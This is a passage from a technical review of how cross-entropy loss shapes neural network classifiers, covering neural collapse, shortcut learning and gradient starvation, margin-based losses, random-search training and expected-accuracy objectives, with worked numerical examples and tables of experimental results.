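A different line of research seems to imply that the choice of loss shouldn't matter. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image networks on cross-entropy long after they had stopped making errors on the training set. They call this period the terminal phase of training. As it went on, the penultimate layer and the final layer approached a simple geometric arrangement:

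- The features of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all the class means, the class means become equally long and as far apart as possible.
- Each class's weight vector in the final layer comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

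The cosine of the angle between any two of the $K$ class means approaches $-1/(K-1)$. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120° at its centre, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the angles are about 90°. The triangles that label smoothing produced in earlier work resemble this arrangement, but Papyan and colleagues used ordinary hard labels.

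They found the pattern in three network designs on seven datasets. Because some datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit, they set the start of the terminal phase at 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet and 99.9% on the others. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that the characteristics of collapse begin to appear before the terminal phase and then develop gradually.

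The maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers explains part of the arrangement. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the features have already collapsed to equally spaced class means, then the maximum-margin classifier has weight vectors aligned with those means and always chooses the class with the nearest mean. The theorem can't explain why the features collapse, since it treats them as fixed.

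Training accuracy can't explain the later stages of collapse either, because it is already nearly as high as it can go. Collapse therefore shows that surplus pressure, the part of the loss's effect that accuracy doesn't require, changes the features as well as the size of the logits.

Papyan and colleagues argue that collapse improves accuracy on new images. In 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and network, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than at the start of the terminal phase, and the median gain across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. But they chose the learning rate that gave the best test error in the last epoch, which favours the later figure. On ImageNet, accuracy fell over the same period, from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet. The evidence for better robustness is more consistent, since by the end of training it generally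 took a larger change to the image to change a network's answer.

### Why several losses share one solution

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and squared error all lead to essentially the same features on the training data if the network is large enough and trains for long enough.

Their theory uses a simplification called the unconstrained feature model, which ignores the layers that produce the features and optimises each training image's feature vector directly, along with the final layer's weights. A penalty on the squared length of both keeps them finite. The justification is that a very large network can map its training images to almost any features.

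In this model, the features of one class merge because merging lowers the penalty without raising the loss. Suppose two photographs of cats have the features (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their squared lengths add up to 20. Replacing both vectors with their average, (2, 2), reduces the sum to 16. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, the loss at the average is no higher than the average loss of the two originals. The same holds for any two images with the same label.

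The argument holds for any labels, as long as every image in a class has the same one. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, prove this for squared error with balanced classes and an arbitrary vector of target values for each class. But if the target vectors are all rotated, the final layer's weight vectors rotate with them and the features don't, so the two no longer line up. The spacing of the class means can also depend on the targets, and Massion and colleagues leave open exactly which targets give equal spacing.

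Zhou and colleagues' main theorem concerns the spacing. For one example with correct class $c$, let $g$ be the amount by which $z_c$ exceeds the average of the wrong logits. Cross-entropy then satisfies

$$L \geq \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-g}\big)$$

with equality only when all the wrong logits are equal. The best features therefore give every wrong class the same logit. Logits are products of features and weights, so the smallest penalty that can produce a given gap rises in proportion to the gap. The equally spaced arrangement produces the gap at the lowest cost. Label smoothing and focal loss have lower bounds of the same kind, and they lead to the same arrangement with a different value of $g$.

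For example, take ten classes and a penalty that costs 0.01 per unit of gap. The best solution then depends on the loss as follows:

| Loss | Best gap | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.8 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 3.4 | 0.77 |

All three solutions have the same shape and give the same answers, but their confidence differs greatly. The losses are therefore equivalent only up to rotation and scale, and their solutions still differ in calibration.

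The theorem requires equally common classes and fewer classes than features. Language models usually have far more tokens in their vocabulary than features in their final layer, so it doesn't apply to them directly. Zhou and colleagues also show that for cross-entropy and label smoothing the model has no misleading local minima, so gradient descent will probably find the collapsed solution. For focal loss, they rule out such minima only where the correct class already has a probability of at least 0.21.

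Zhou and colleagues then trained a double-width WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with each of the four losses. Under every loss, training accuracy reached 100%, the measures of collapse fell to small values, and test accuracy was nearly the same. With narrower networks or shorter training, the losses sometimes gave noticeably different test accuracies. They conclude that when one loss beats another, training has not reached the collapsed solution.

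### How training length and capacity might reconcile the findings

Kornblith and colleagues found that different losses produce very different features, while Zhou and colleagues found that the features are nearly the same. Both findings can be true because the two groups studied networks in very different states. The table also includes the ImageNet ResNet of Papyan and colleagues.

| | Kornblith and colleagues | Papyan and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
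|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50, double width |
| Training images | ImageNet, 1.3 million | ImageNet, 600,000 | CIFAR-10, 45,000 |
| Data augmentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epochs | 146 to 196 | 300 | 800 |
| Training accuracy | 92% to 94% | At least 99.6% | 100% |

Kornblith and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out images was highest, well before the terminal phase, when their networks still misclassified at least 6% of the training images. The unconstrained feature model assumes that the network can give every training image whatever features minimize the loss, which was not true of these networks at that stage.

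They also computed one of Papyan and colleagues' measures of collapse, which compares variation within classes with variation between them and is zero at complete collapse. It was 21.2 under plain cross-entropy, 9.0 under label smoothing and 2.7 under the logit penalty. On this view, all the losses could lead towards the same arrangement, with plain cross-entropy furthest from it when training stopped.

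On that account, plain cross-entropy's advantage would come from tightening the clusters more slowly. The linear theory describes a similar effect, in which growth in the scale of the weights lowers the loss quickly while their direction converges extremely slowly. A loss that limits the scale leaves the network with fewer ways to reduce it besides tightening the clusters.

One of Kornblith and colleagues' results complicates this explanation. Under plain cross-entropy, class separation on the training set peaked at epoch 32 and then fell until training stopped at epoch 146, whereas under every other loss it was highest at the end. So the features under different losses were not becoming more alike over this period. For them to converge, separation under plain cross-entropy would have to start rising again. It might do so once the network had fitted nearly all the training images, but these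 runs didn't go that far.

Neither group ran a complete test, which would continue training networks with several losses on ImageNet until all of them had collapsed, and then compare transfer. Zhou and colleagues base their claim of equal performance on accuracy and explicitly leave transfer and robustness to later work.

Reaching that limit on a large dataset may not be desirable. The ResNet that Papyan and colleagues trained into the terminal phase on ImageNet ended with 64.5% test accuracy, compared with 77.0% for a smaller network that Kornblith and colleagues trained with the same loss. Much of this gap probably arises because Papyan and colleagues used fewer than half the images and no augmentation. But conditions that make a training set easy to fit completely can also make a network worse on new images, so a result about the limit may have little bearing on the networks people deploy.

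### Collapse on training images and transfer to new classes

Even if two losses gave identical features on the training images, their features could differ on new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) used cross-entropy on five datasets and measured collapse separately on training and test images. The training features usually collapsed almost completely, but the test features did not collapse on any dataset.

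Complete collapse on test images is unrealistic to expect. If every new image landed on the mean of its correct class, the features would give the best possible answer for each image, even after training on only ten examples. Collapse on training images isn't enough for good accuracy, because a network could place its training images perfectly and new ones at random. It isn't necessary either. Hui and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that saw each example at most once, and so had no training set to memorise, performed as well as networks that fitted their training data.

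More training data can make test features cluster more tightly and training features less tightly, as Hui and colleagues found when they increased a CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images. They stopped each run at the same very low loss, and expect that with unlimited training the training features would collapse completely at every dataset size.

They also tested how collapse affects transfer, keeping the loss the same. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with only two labels, "animal" and "object", and saved it at several points during training. They then fine-tuned every layer of each saved network on different images to distinguish eight classes, such as cat, horse, ship and truck. Networks that had collapsed more during the two-class training were less accurate on the eight-class task. The same pattern appeared in a smaller network trained first to tell odd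 digits from even ones and then to identify each digit.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose ten equally common classes form two groups of five, and a network maps every image in a group to the same point. A classifier that uses only these frozen features can't tell the five classes in a group apart. At best, it predicts one class for each group and is right 20% of the time.

These experiments were small, with only 100 test images in the digit task. The more collapsed networks had also trained for longer, so some other effect of long training could have made them harder to fine-tune. Hui and colleagues found a difference after full fine-tuning, while Kornblith and colleagues found almost none. The pretraining tasks may explain the discrepancy, because a network that has to distinguish 1,000 classes must keep far more information than one that only separates animals from objects.

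Still, if these results hold for larger networks, longer training would probably make the losses more alike by making the frozen features from all of them, including plain cross-entropy, worse for new classes. Zhou and colleagues mention losses designed to discourage collapse and preserve variety within classes, which other researchers have found to improve transfer.

Plain cross-entropy has no term that rewards variation within classes. In the unconstrained feature model, cross-entropy with a weight penalty is lowest when that variation is gone. The features that transferred best in Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of losses therefore came from networks still far from this minimum. How well they transferred depended on where training stopped as well as on the loss, so neither the cross-entropy formula nor ImageNet accuracy would have been enough to predict it.

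## Useful features left unlearned once the loss is small

A network can fail to learn a useful feature because an easier one has already made the loss small. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a classifier that detects grass gets most of them right, so it has little error left from which to learn the shape of a cow. Researchers call grass a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

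*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a theory of cross-entropy training.

### How a strong feature starves a weak one

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, colour and shape. Once the signs are flipped so that every label is positive, every training example has a colour value of 3 and a shape value of 1. Either input alone predicts the label perfectly. Each example changes the shape weight in proportion to its remaining error, $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. At $p = 0.99$, the update is 1% as large as it would be for a completely wrong answer.

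The two weights start at zero and grow in the ratio 3 to 1. When $p$ reaches 0.99, the score is 4.6, with 4.14 coming from colour and 0.46 from shape. A new example with the usual shape but no colour gets a probability of only 0.61. For shape alone to give 0.99, the score on the training examples would have to reach 46. With very small steps, that takes roughly $10^{17}$ times as long as learning shape would have taken if the colour input had always been zero.

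Giving the score a finite target doesn't help on these data. Squared error with a target score of 4.6 stops at the same weights, because every update is a multiple of (3, 1) under any loss. The choice of loss matters only when examples contain the features in different proportions.

Pezeshki and colleagues analyse that case for very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights. They split what such a network can learn into independent directions, which they call features. They say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens under cross-entropy with a weight penalty, for two classes and two weakly coupled features of unequal strength.

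One of their illustrations has two training examples, with margins of $0.8r_1 - 0.6r_2$ and $0.6r_1 + 0.8r_2$. Each response $r$ is a feature's strength multiplied by its weight. Feature 2 always has a strength of 2. Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared weights, or of squared logits, gives these solutions:

| Loss | $r_2$ when feature 1 has strength 2 | $r_2$ when feature 1 has strength 6 |
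|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, weight penalty | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Cross-entropy, logit penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squared error with target 1, weight penalty | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The targets differ between rows, so only changes within a row are meaningful. Under cross-entropy with a weight penalty, strengthening feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 by about a third. Squared error splits into a separate term for each feature, so strengthening one doesn't change the response to the other.

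Pezeshki and colleagues propose a logit penalty called spectral decoupling as a remedy. It penalises the squared logits instead of the squared weights, which gives every example's logit a finite target. A network can lower the loss on a difficult example by relying more on a feature it has already learned, but that raises the logits of all the other examples with that feature and increases their penalty. Learning a new feature avoids this extra penalty.

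### Coloured digits and hair colour

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured MNIST, where a network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each digit is red or green. They merged two training sets, one in which colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and one in which it agreed 80% of the time. In the test set, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy.

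| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy with logit penalty | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Plain cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalised network had still learned colour. On blank images with reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%, but the network trained with plain cross-entropy made completely confident predictions, while the penalised network's predictions were less confident. When an image did contain a digit, its shape could therefore outweigh the colour in the penalised network.

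This experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about starvation. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so relying on colour would help a classifier fit the training data under any loss. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the penalty's settings using the test environment, and they describe the result as a probe of how much the penalty can control what a network learns.

In their other main test, they trained a 50-layer ResNet on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to distinguish blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images showed blond men. With plain cross-entropy, accuracy was 94.6% overall but 40.4% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. With the penalty, it was 91.6% overall and 83.2% on the worst group. They tuned the four settings of this version of the penalty, two for each class, for the worst group.

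Much of that gain may reflect tuning. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tuned the learning rate and weight decay of plain cross-entropy for the worst group too. It then reached 72.8% on CelebA, compared with 81.4% for the penalty, which cut the gap from 43 points to 9.

The penalty also raised a small image network's accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 images that Pezeshki and colleagues had altered slightly to cause mistakes, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%. But the penalty doesn't make features more useful in general, since Kornblith and colleagues found that a similar one made ImageNet features transfer worse to most of the new tasks they tested.

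### A preference for simple features

Networks may prefer simple features regardless of the loss. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a feature as simpler if the best decision boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces. They built datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predict the label perfectly.

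In one dataset, every image showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their answers, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. On synthetic data, networks relied entirely on one simple feature even when 249 complex ones were available.

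The preference for simple features can also lower ordinary test accuracy. When the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and the complex ones 100%, networks still used the simple one and scored about 95%. They reached 100% once Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns a linear feature and almost ignores a more complex one. Their theorem uses the hinge loss, so the preference doesn't require cross-entropy, which always rewards more confidence. Starvation in a broader sense is still possible, because an example stops contributing to the gradient once the simple feature has brought it past the hinge loss's threshold.

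The theorem covers only a small, fixed number of training steps. Puli and colleagues object that a bias early in training doesn't explain why networks fail to learn the better features later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) partly answers this objection by proving that, in a task where the label depends on whether two inputs agree, the shortcut competes with the true feature and eventually suppresses it.

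### Changing only the loss

Puli and colleagues varied the loss while keeping the data and model the same. In their linear task, one input equals the label, and a shortcut input ten times as large matches the label 90% of the time in training but 10% in testing. The other 298 inputs are noise. After 50,000 epochs on 1,000 examples, plain cross-entropy had a training loss of about $10^{-9}$ and a test accuracy below 40%. With the logit penalty, test accuracy reached 100% within 5,000 epochs. The two losses also differed this way in a two-layer network.

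Three examples show why. Each input consists of the shortcut, the true feature and noise, in that order. The inputs are (10, 1, 1), (10, 1, −1) and (−10, 1, 20), and all labels are positive, so the shortcut is wrong in the third example. Gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the maximum-margin direction, (0.108, 0.023, 0.103), which uses the shortcut for the first two examples and noise to memorise the third. It misclassifies a new example at (−10, 1, 1). A loss that is lowest when every margin equals 1 has its minimum at (0, 1, 0), which uses only the true feature and classifies the new example correctly.

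Both classifiers have perfect training accuracy, but cross-entropy training still favors the maximum-margin solution because large inputs need only small weights. A classifier that uses only the true feature needs a weight vector more than six times as long to reach the same smallest margin.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcuts to margin maximization rather than starvation. The starvation theorem assumes that different examples have almost nothing in common. That assumption is false in their linear task, yet the logit penalty still works there, and they argue that it does so by making the margins more equal. Their own guarantee, that equal margins force a linear model to use the true feature, holds only when the model has fewer inputs than training examples.

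They also compared losses on real datasets, fine-tuning a ResNet on images and a BERT model on text. Waterbirds tests whether a network identifies birds by their background, and CivilComments whether it treats mentions of demographic groups as signs of a toxic comment. These are accuracies on the worst group:

| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
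| With logit penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Three other losses that limit margins | 79.4% to 82.8% | 75.9% to 78.6% | 67.8% to 69.6% |

Every alternative did 5 to 10 points better. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two CelebA runs with plain cross-entropy differed widely. The alternatives also had separate settings for each class, which could have helped with unbalanced classes even if they didn't reduce reliance on shortcuts.

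Squared error is a useful check, since it has a finite target and no maximum-margin bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed it for linear networks on clustered data, where the shortcut fits the large clusters and fails on the small ones. If the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

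$$\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The preference for the large clusters therefore comes from their size and the spread of the data.

Adding the logit penalty to squared error wouldn't remove this preference in a linear model. The sum is equivalent to squared error with a smaller target, so the weights shrink without changing direction. Lim and colleagues also show that shortcuts can still dominate when the margins are penalised, and conclude that the maximum-margin bias isn't the only major cause. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise shows that penalised regression can rely on shortcuts. Over some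 range of penalty strengths, increasing the penalty improved ordinary test loss but made the model rely more on the shortcut.

### Data, architecture and optimiser

The initial preference for a shortcut doesn't depend on cross-entropy. If a linear model starts from zero weights, all the margins are zero, so any loss that depends only on the margin has the same slope for every example. The first step is therefore in the same direction under all such losses. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, this step increases the shortcut's weight about eight times as much as the true feature's, because the shortcut is ten times larger and agrees with the label 80 percentage points more often than it disagrees. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simple network model, where training favors the shortcut if its strength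 multiplied by the data imbalance exceeds the true feature's strength.

Changing the inputs can remove the preference without changing the loss function. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) whitened the inputs, rescaling and decorrelating them so that every direction had the same variance. On simulated data with a large shortcut, ordinary logistic regression then became almost perfectly accurate even on the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples.

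For a linear model on centred data, a logit penalty is the same as a weight penalty after whitening, because the sum of squared logits is proportional to the squared length of the weights on the whitened inputs. One can therefore describe the same remedy as a change to the loss or to the data, so there is no unique way to determine how much each contributes to leaving useful features unlearned.

The amount of data also affects which features networks learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that networks move from shortcuts to complex features once there are enough examples for the better predictions to justify a more complex model. Networks on a partly synthetic benchmark followed that pattern. The activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, has an effect too. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed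 only this function and shifted networks towards either the digit or the photograph in images that combined the two. With enough training, though, the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features.

The optimiser's settings can matter more than the choice of loss function. In the CelebA experiments of Puli and colleagues, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of models trained with plain cross-entropy by more than 20 points. Replacing well-tuned cross-entropy with another loss raised that accuracy by at most 10 points.

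Cross-entropy therefore probably strengthens and preserves a reliance on shortcuts that has another cause. In the linear task, changing the loss removed the shortcut completely, so cross-entropy determined the outcome there. On the real datasets, the worst group's error rate was still 17% to 30% under the best alternative. Some of that error comes from mislabelled photographs in CelebA rather than from shortcuts, but the controlled comparisons support only a moderate role for cross-entropy outside constructed examples.

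## Training on accuracy directly

One way to test whether cross-entropy inflates logits and makes networks overconfident is to train for accuracy instead and see whether both effects disappear. Gradient descent can't optimize accuracy directly, so researchers have tried three substitutes: a loss whose gradient is zero once an example is classified correctly by a fixed margin, a random search that accepts any network with full training accuracy, and a classifier that samples its answers from probabilities set by the weights, so that its expected accuracy changes smoothly with them. The third is closest to ordinary training, and its logits grow just as they do under cross-entropy.

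### A loss that stops at a margin

For one two-class example with margin $u$, the hinge loss is

$$\max(0,\ 1 - u)$$

The hinge loss pushes the margin up with a constant strength of 1 until the margin reaches 1, and then stops, so it doesn't drive the logits to grow without limit. It still differs from accuracy, because it is lower at a margin of 1 than at 0.5, and lower at −1 than at −5, though accuracy is the same within each pair.

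That remaining surplus pressure can reduce accuracy. *EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives an example with three points on a line, two negative at −0.25 and 0 and one positive at 0.25. The model's score is $x - b$, where the threshold $b$ is its only adjustable number. Any threshold between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three points correctly. But cross-entropy is lowest at 0.7 and the hinge loss anywhere from 0.75 to 1, so minimizing either one misclassifies the positive point in exchange for larger margins on the two negative ones.

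The example depends on fixing the scale of the score. If the model could also multiply its score by a weight, the data would be separable, and gradient descent on cross-entropy would approach the maximum-margin solution, which puts the threshold at 0.125. Cross-entropy would then reach full accuracy because the logits grow.

When no classifier of the chosen type fits the data, a convex loss can fail much more badly. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) prove this in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* with a one-dimensional dataset. In a numerical example of this kind, 90% of the examples lie close to zero, with positives at 0.05 and negatives at −0.05. The other 10% lie far out on the wrong side, with positives at −1 and negatives at 1. A linear classifier with a positive weight gets 90% right. But at a weight of zero, the distant examples push the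 weight negative with a gradient proportional to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while the close ones push it positive with a gradient proportional to only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Both cross-entropy and the hinge loss are therefore lowest at a negative weight, which gets only 10% right.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a guarantee for data with a clearer margin. Suppose inputs have length at most 1, and some linear classifier with weights of length at most $B$ gives all but a fraction $\nu$ of examples a margin of at least 1. The classifier with the lowest hinge loss then has an error rate of at most $(B+1)\nu$, which is 10% when $B = 9$ and $\nu$ = 1%. No convex loss can guarantee an error rate below half this bound. Their lower bounds on worst-case error grow with $B$ at about the same rate for cross-entropy and hinge loss, but quadratically for squared hinge loss. So in these worst cases, stopping at a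 margin doesn't seem to give the hinge loss much of an advantage over cross-entropy.

### Random search for accurate networks

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. Their guess-and-check method draws random weights repeatedly until a network classifies every training example correctly. They applied it to LeNet networks with more than 10,000 weights, using 2 to 32 training images from two classes. The method isn't practical for much larger training sets. A classifier that labeled each image by coin toss would fit 16 images about once in 65,536 attempts and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion.

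Guess-and-check does not select for the size of the logits. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies the logits of these networks by ten without changing any answers, so the procedure accepts either both the original and the scaled network or neither.

Chiang and colleagues reported that the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, according to which the weight settings that generalise well take up far more space than those that fit the training data but generalise badly. If this fully explained generalisation, surplus pressure would contribute little to accuracy on new data.

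However, they compared networks with similar training losses, after normalising the weights to remove differences in scale. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they write that gradient descent would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses. Even among networks with perfect training accuracy, those with lower normalised losses did better on new images. Matching the losses therefore holds fixed much of what cross-entropy rewards beyond accuracy.

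Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that gradient descent's advantage over guess-and-check depended on the starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks by each method to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With starting weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, gradient descent on cross-entropy reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy didn't change.

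The large starting weights produced such large logits that the loss and its gradient almost vanished once the network classified every training image correctly. Training then stopped with small margins relative to the scale of the network. Gradient descent resembled random search because the large logits had removed most of the pressure that cross-entropy normally adds beyond correct classification.

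Peleg and Hein then used gradient descent on cross-entropy to train networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet the further training raised test accuracy in almost all cases. This is some of the clearest evidence that the pressure cross-entropy continues to exert after training accuracy reaches 100% can be useful. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser, since both affect which solution gradient descent approaches, but a rule based only on training accuracy would have left these networks unchanged.

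The advantage seems to shrink with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Instead of waiting for random guesses to succeed, they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks with full training accuracy, for their basic network on ten classes of handwritten digits:

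| Training images | Random network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

On photographs of clothing, the gap for the same network fell from 27.1 to 9.1 points. There were exceptions to the trend, such as a deeper network whose gap on the digits rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points as the number of images increased from 300 to 600. Because weights of +1 and −1 can't grow, gradient descent's remaining advantage can't come from unlimited growth in the logits. Pakman and colleagues studied much smaller training sets than most networks are trained on, and their largest calculation still took 645 hours.

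Theory also helps explain why random networks that fit the data can generalise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ drawn at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a large volume of weight settings in the bigger network computes nearly the same function. They prove that the random network's error is at most $wdWD/n$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and derive similar rates for classifiers chosen only for getting every training example right. Some of what people credit to the loss or the optimiser may therefore come from the architecture.

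### Expected accuracy and its gradient

A classifier can also draw its answer at random, choosing each class with its softmax probability. Its chance of being right on an example is the probability $p_c$ it assigns to the correct class, and its expected accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the examples. In *On Expected Accuracy*, İrsoy (2019) tested this average as a replacement for cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithms of the same probabilities.

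With two classes and a margin $u$, the probability of the correct class is $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. Differentiating each objective gives the strength with which it pulls the margin up:

$$\text{cross-entropy: } 1 - \sigma(u), \qquad \text{expected accuracy: } \sigma(u)\,\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)$$

| Margin | Pull from cross-entropy | Pull from hinge loss | Pull from expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
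| −5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.0066 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0066 |

Margins also grow without limit when a classifier is trained on expected accuracy instead of cross-entropy. A larger margin always increases expected accuracy, because a classifier that samples its answer from its predicted probabilities makes fewer mistakes as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. At a margin of 5, the two objectives have gradients of almost the same size. On the four support vectors used earlier to illustrate logit growth, with the same step size as before, both objectives give the same margins to one decimal place after 1,000 steps and after 1,000,000.

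Cross-entropy and expected accuracy differ most on misclassified examples. At a margin of −5, the cross-entropy gradient is about 150 times as large as the gradient of expected accuracy. With any number of classes, the gradient of expected accuracy is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_c$, the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it is much smaller on examples that the network gets badly wrong. Focal loss instead shrinks the gradient on examples that the network already gets right with confidence.

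Ignoring examples that the classifier gets badly wrong can help when their labels are mistaken, but it also makes training unreliable. In the dataset adapted from Ben-David and colleagues, expected accuracy approaches its highest value, 0.9, as the weight grows towards plus infinity. Yet gradient ascent from a weight of zero settles near −1.9, where the classifier's most probable answer is right for only 10% of examples. It reaches the better solution only if it starts above 1.9. Cross-entropy has no suboptimal local minima for a linear model, but on these data its single minimum is also at a negative weight.

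The proof of the maximum-margin theorem also fails here, because the gradient of expected accuracy can vanish while some margins go to minus infinity. Training may therefore never classify every example correctly, even when a perfect classifier exists.

### Overconfidence as the best policy

Take again the photographs for which "cat" is the right label 70% of the time. If a classifier answers "cat" with probability $q$, its expected accuracy is

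$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

If 70% of a group of photographs are labelled "cat" and the rest share one other label, a model that says "cat" with probability $q$ has an expected accuracy of $0.7q + 0.3(1 - q)$. This is 0.58 at $q = 0.7$ and rises to its maximum of 0.70 at $q = 1$. Someone who says "cat" to 70% of these photographs at random is therefore right less often than someone who says "cat" every time. İrsoy notes that, in general, the best predictor for expected accuracy on the whole population puts all its probability on the most common label. Cross-entropy is instead lowest at $q = 0.7$, because it is a proper scoring rule.

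Training on expected accuracy rewards overconfidence even with unlimited data. The gradient at a logit difference of $z$ is $0.4\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is always positive, so the logit difference keeps growing. The overconfidence that comes from cross-entropy, by contrast, shrinks as data accumulate.

Higher confidence improves the score here only because the classifier draws its answer at random. Ordinary accuracy is the same for every $q$ above 0.5, so random search, which uses ordinary accuracy, does not favor higher confidence. The smooth version of accuracy that gradient descent can follow constantly pushes confidence up.

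### Accuracy in trained classifiers

In a ten-class digit task, İrsoy found that linear classifiers trained on expected accuracy often did better than those trained on cross-entropy, but stalled early in training. In one of ten runs, the classifier never got past the stall. At one point the gradients were about a hundredth of the size of those from cross-entropy, but raising the learning rate a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. This would make sense if badly wrong examples cause the stall, because a higher learning rate doesn't change how much weight those examples get relative to the others.

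İrsoy's remedy was to add a tenth of the log-probability to each example's expected accuracy. At a margin of −5, this raises the gradient from 0.0066 to 0.106. It also gives the photographs labelled "cat" 70% of the time a finite optimal margin, though that margin corresponds to a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.7.

A small network's error rate on digits was 1.49% with cross-entropy and 1.40% with the mixture. When 5% of the training examples received random labels, the rates were 1.77% and 1.61%. On a task of finding names in text, random labels lowered accuracy with cross-entropy from 97.36% to 97.12%, while accuracy with the mixture stayed at 97.37%. Without added noise, the differences were small or absent on most of the larger tasks. An 18-layer ResNet reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and 92.4% with the mixture, which wasn't a significant difference.

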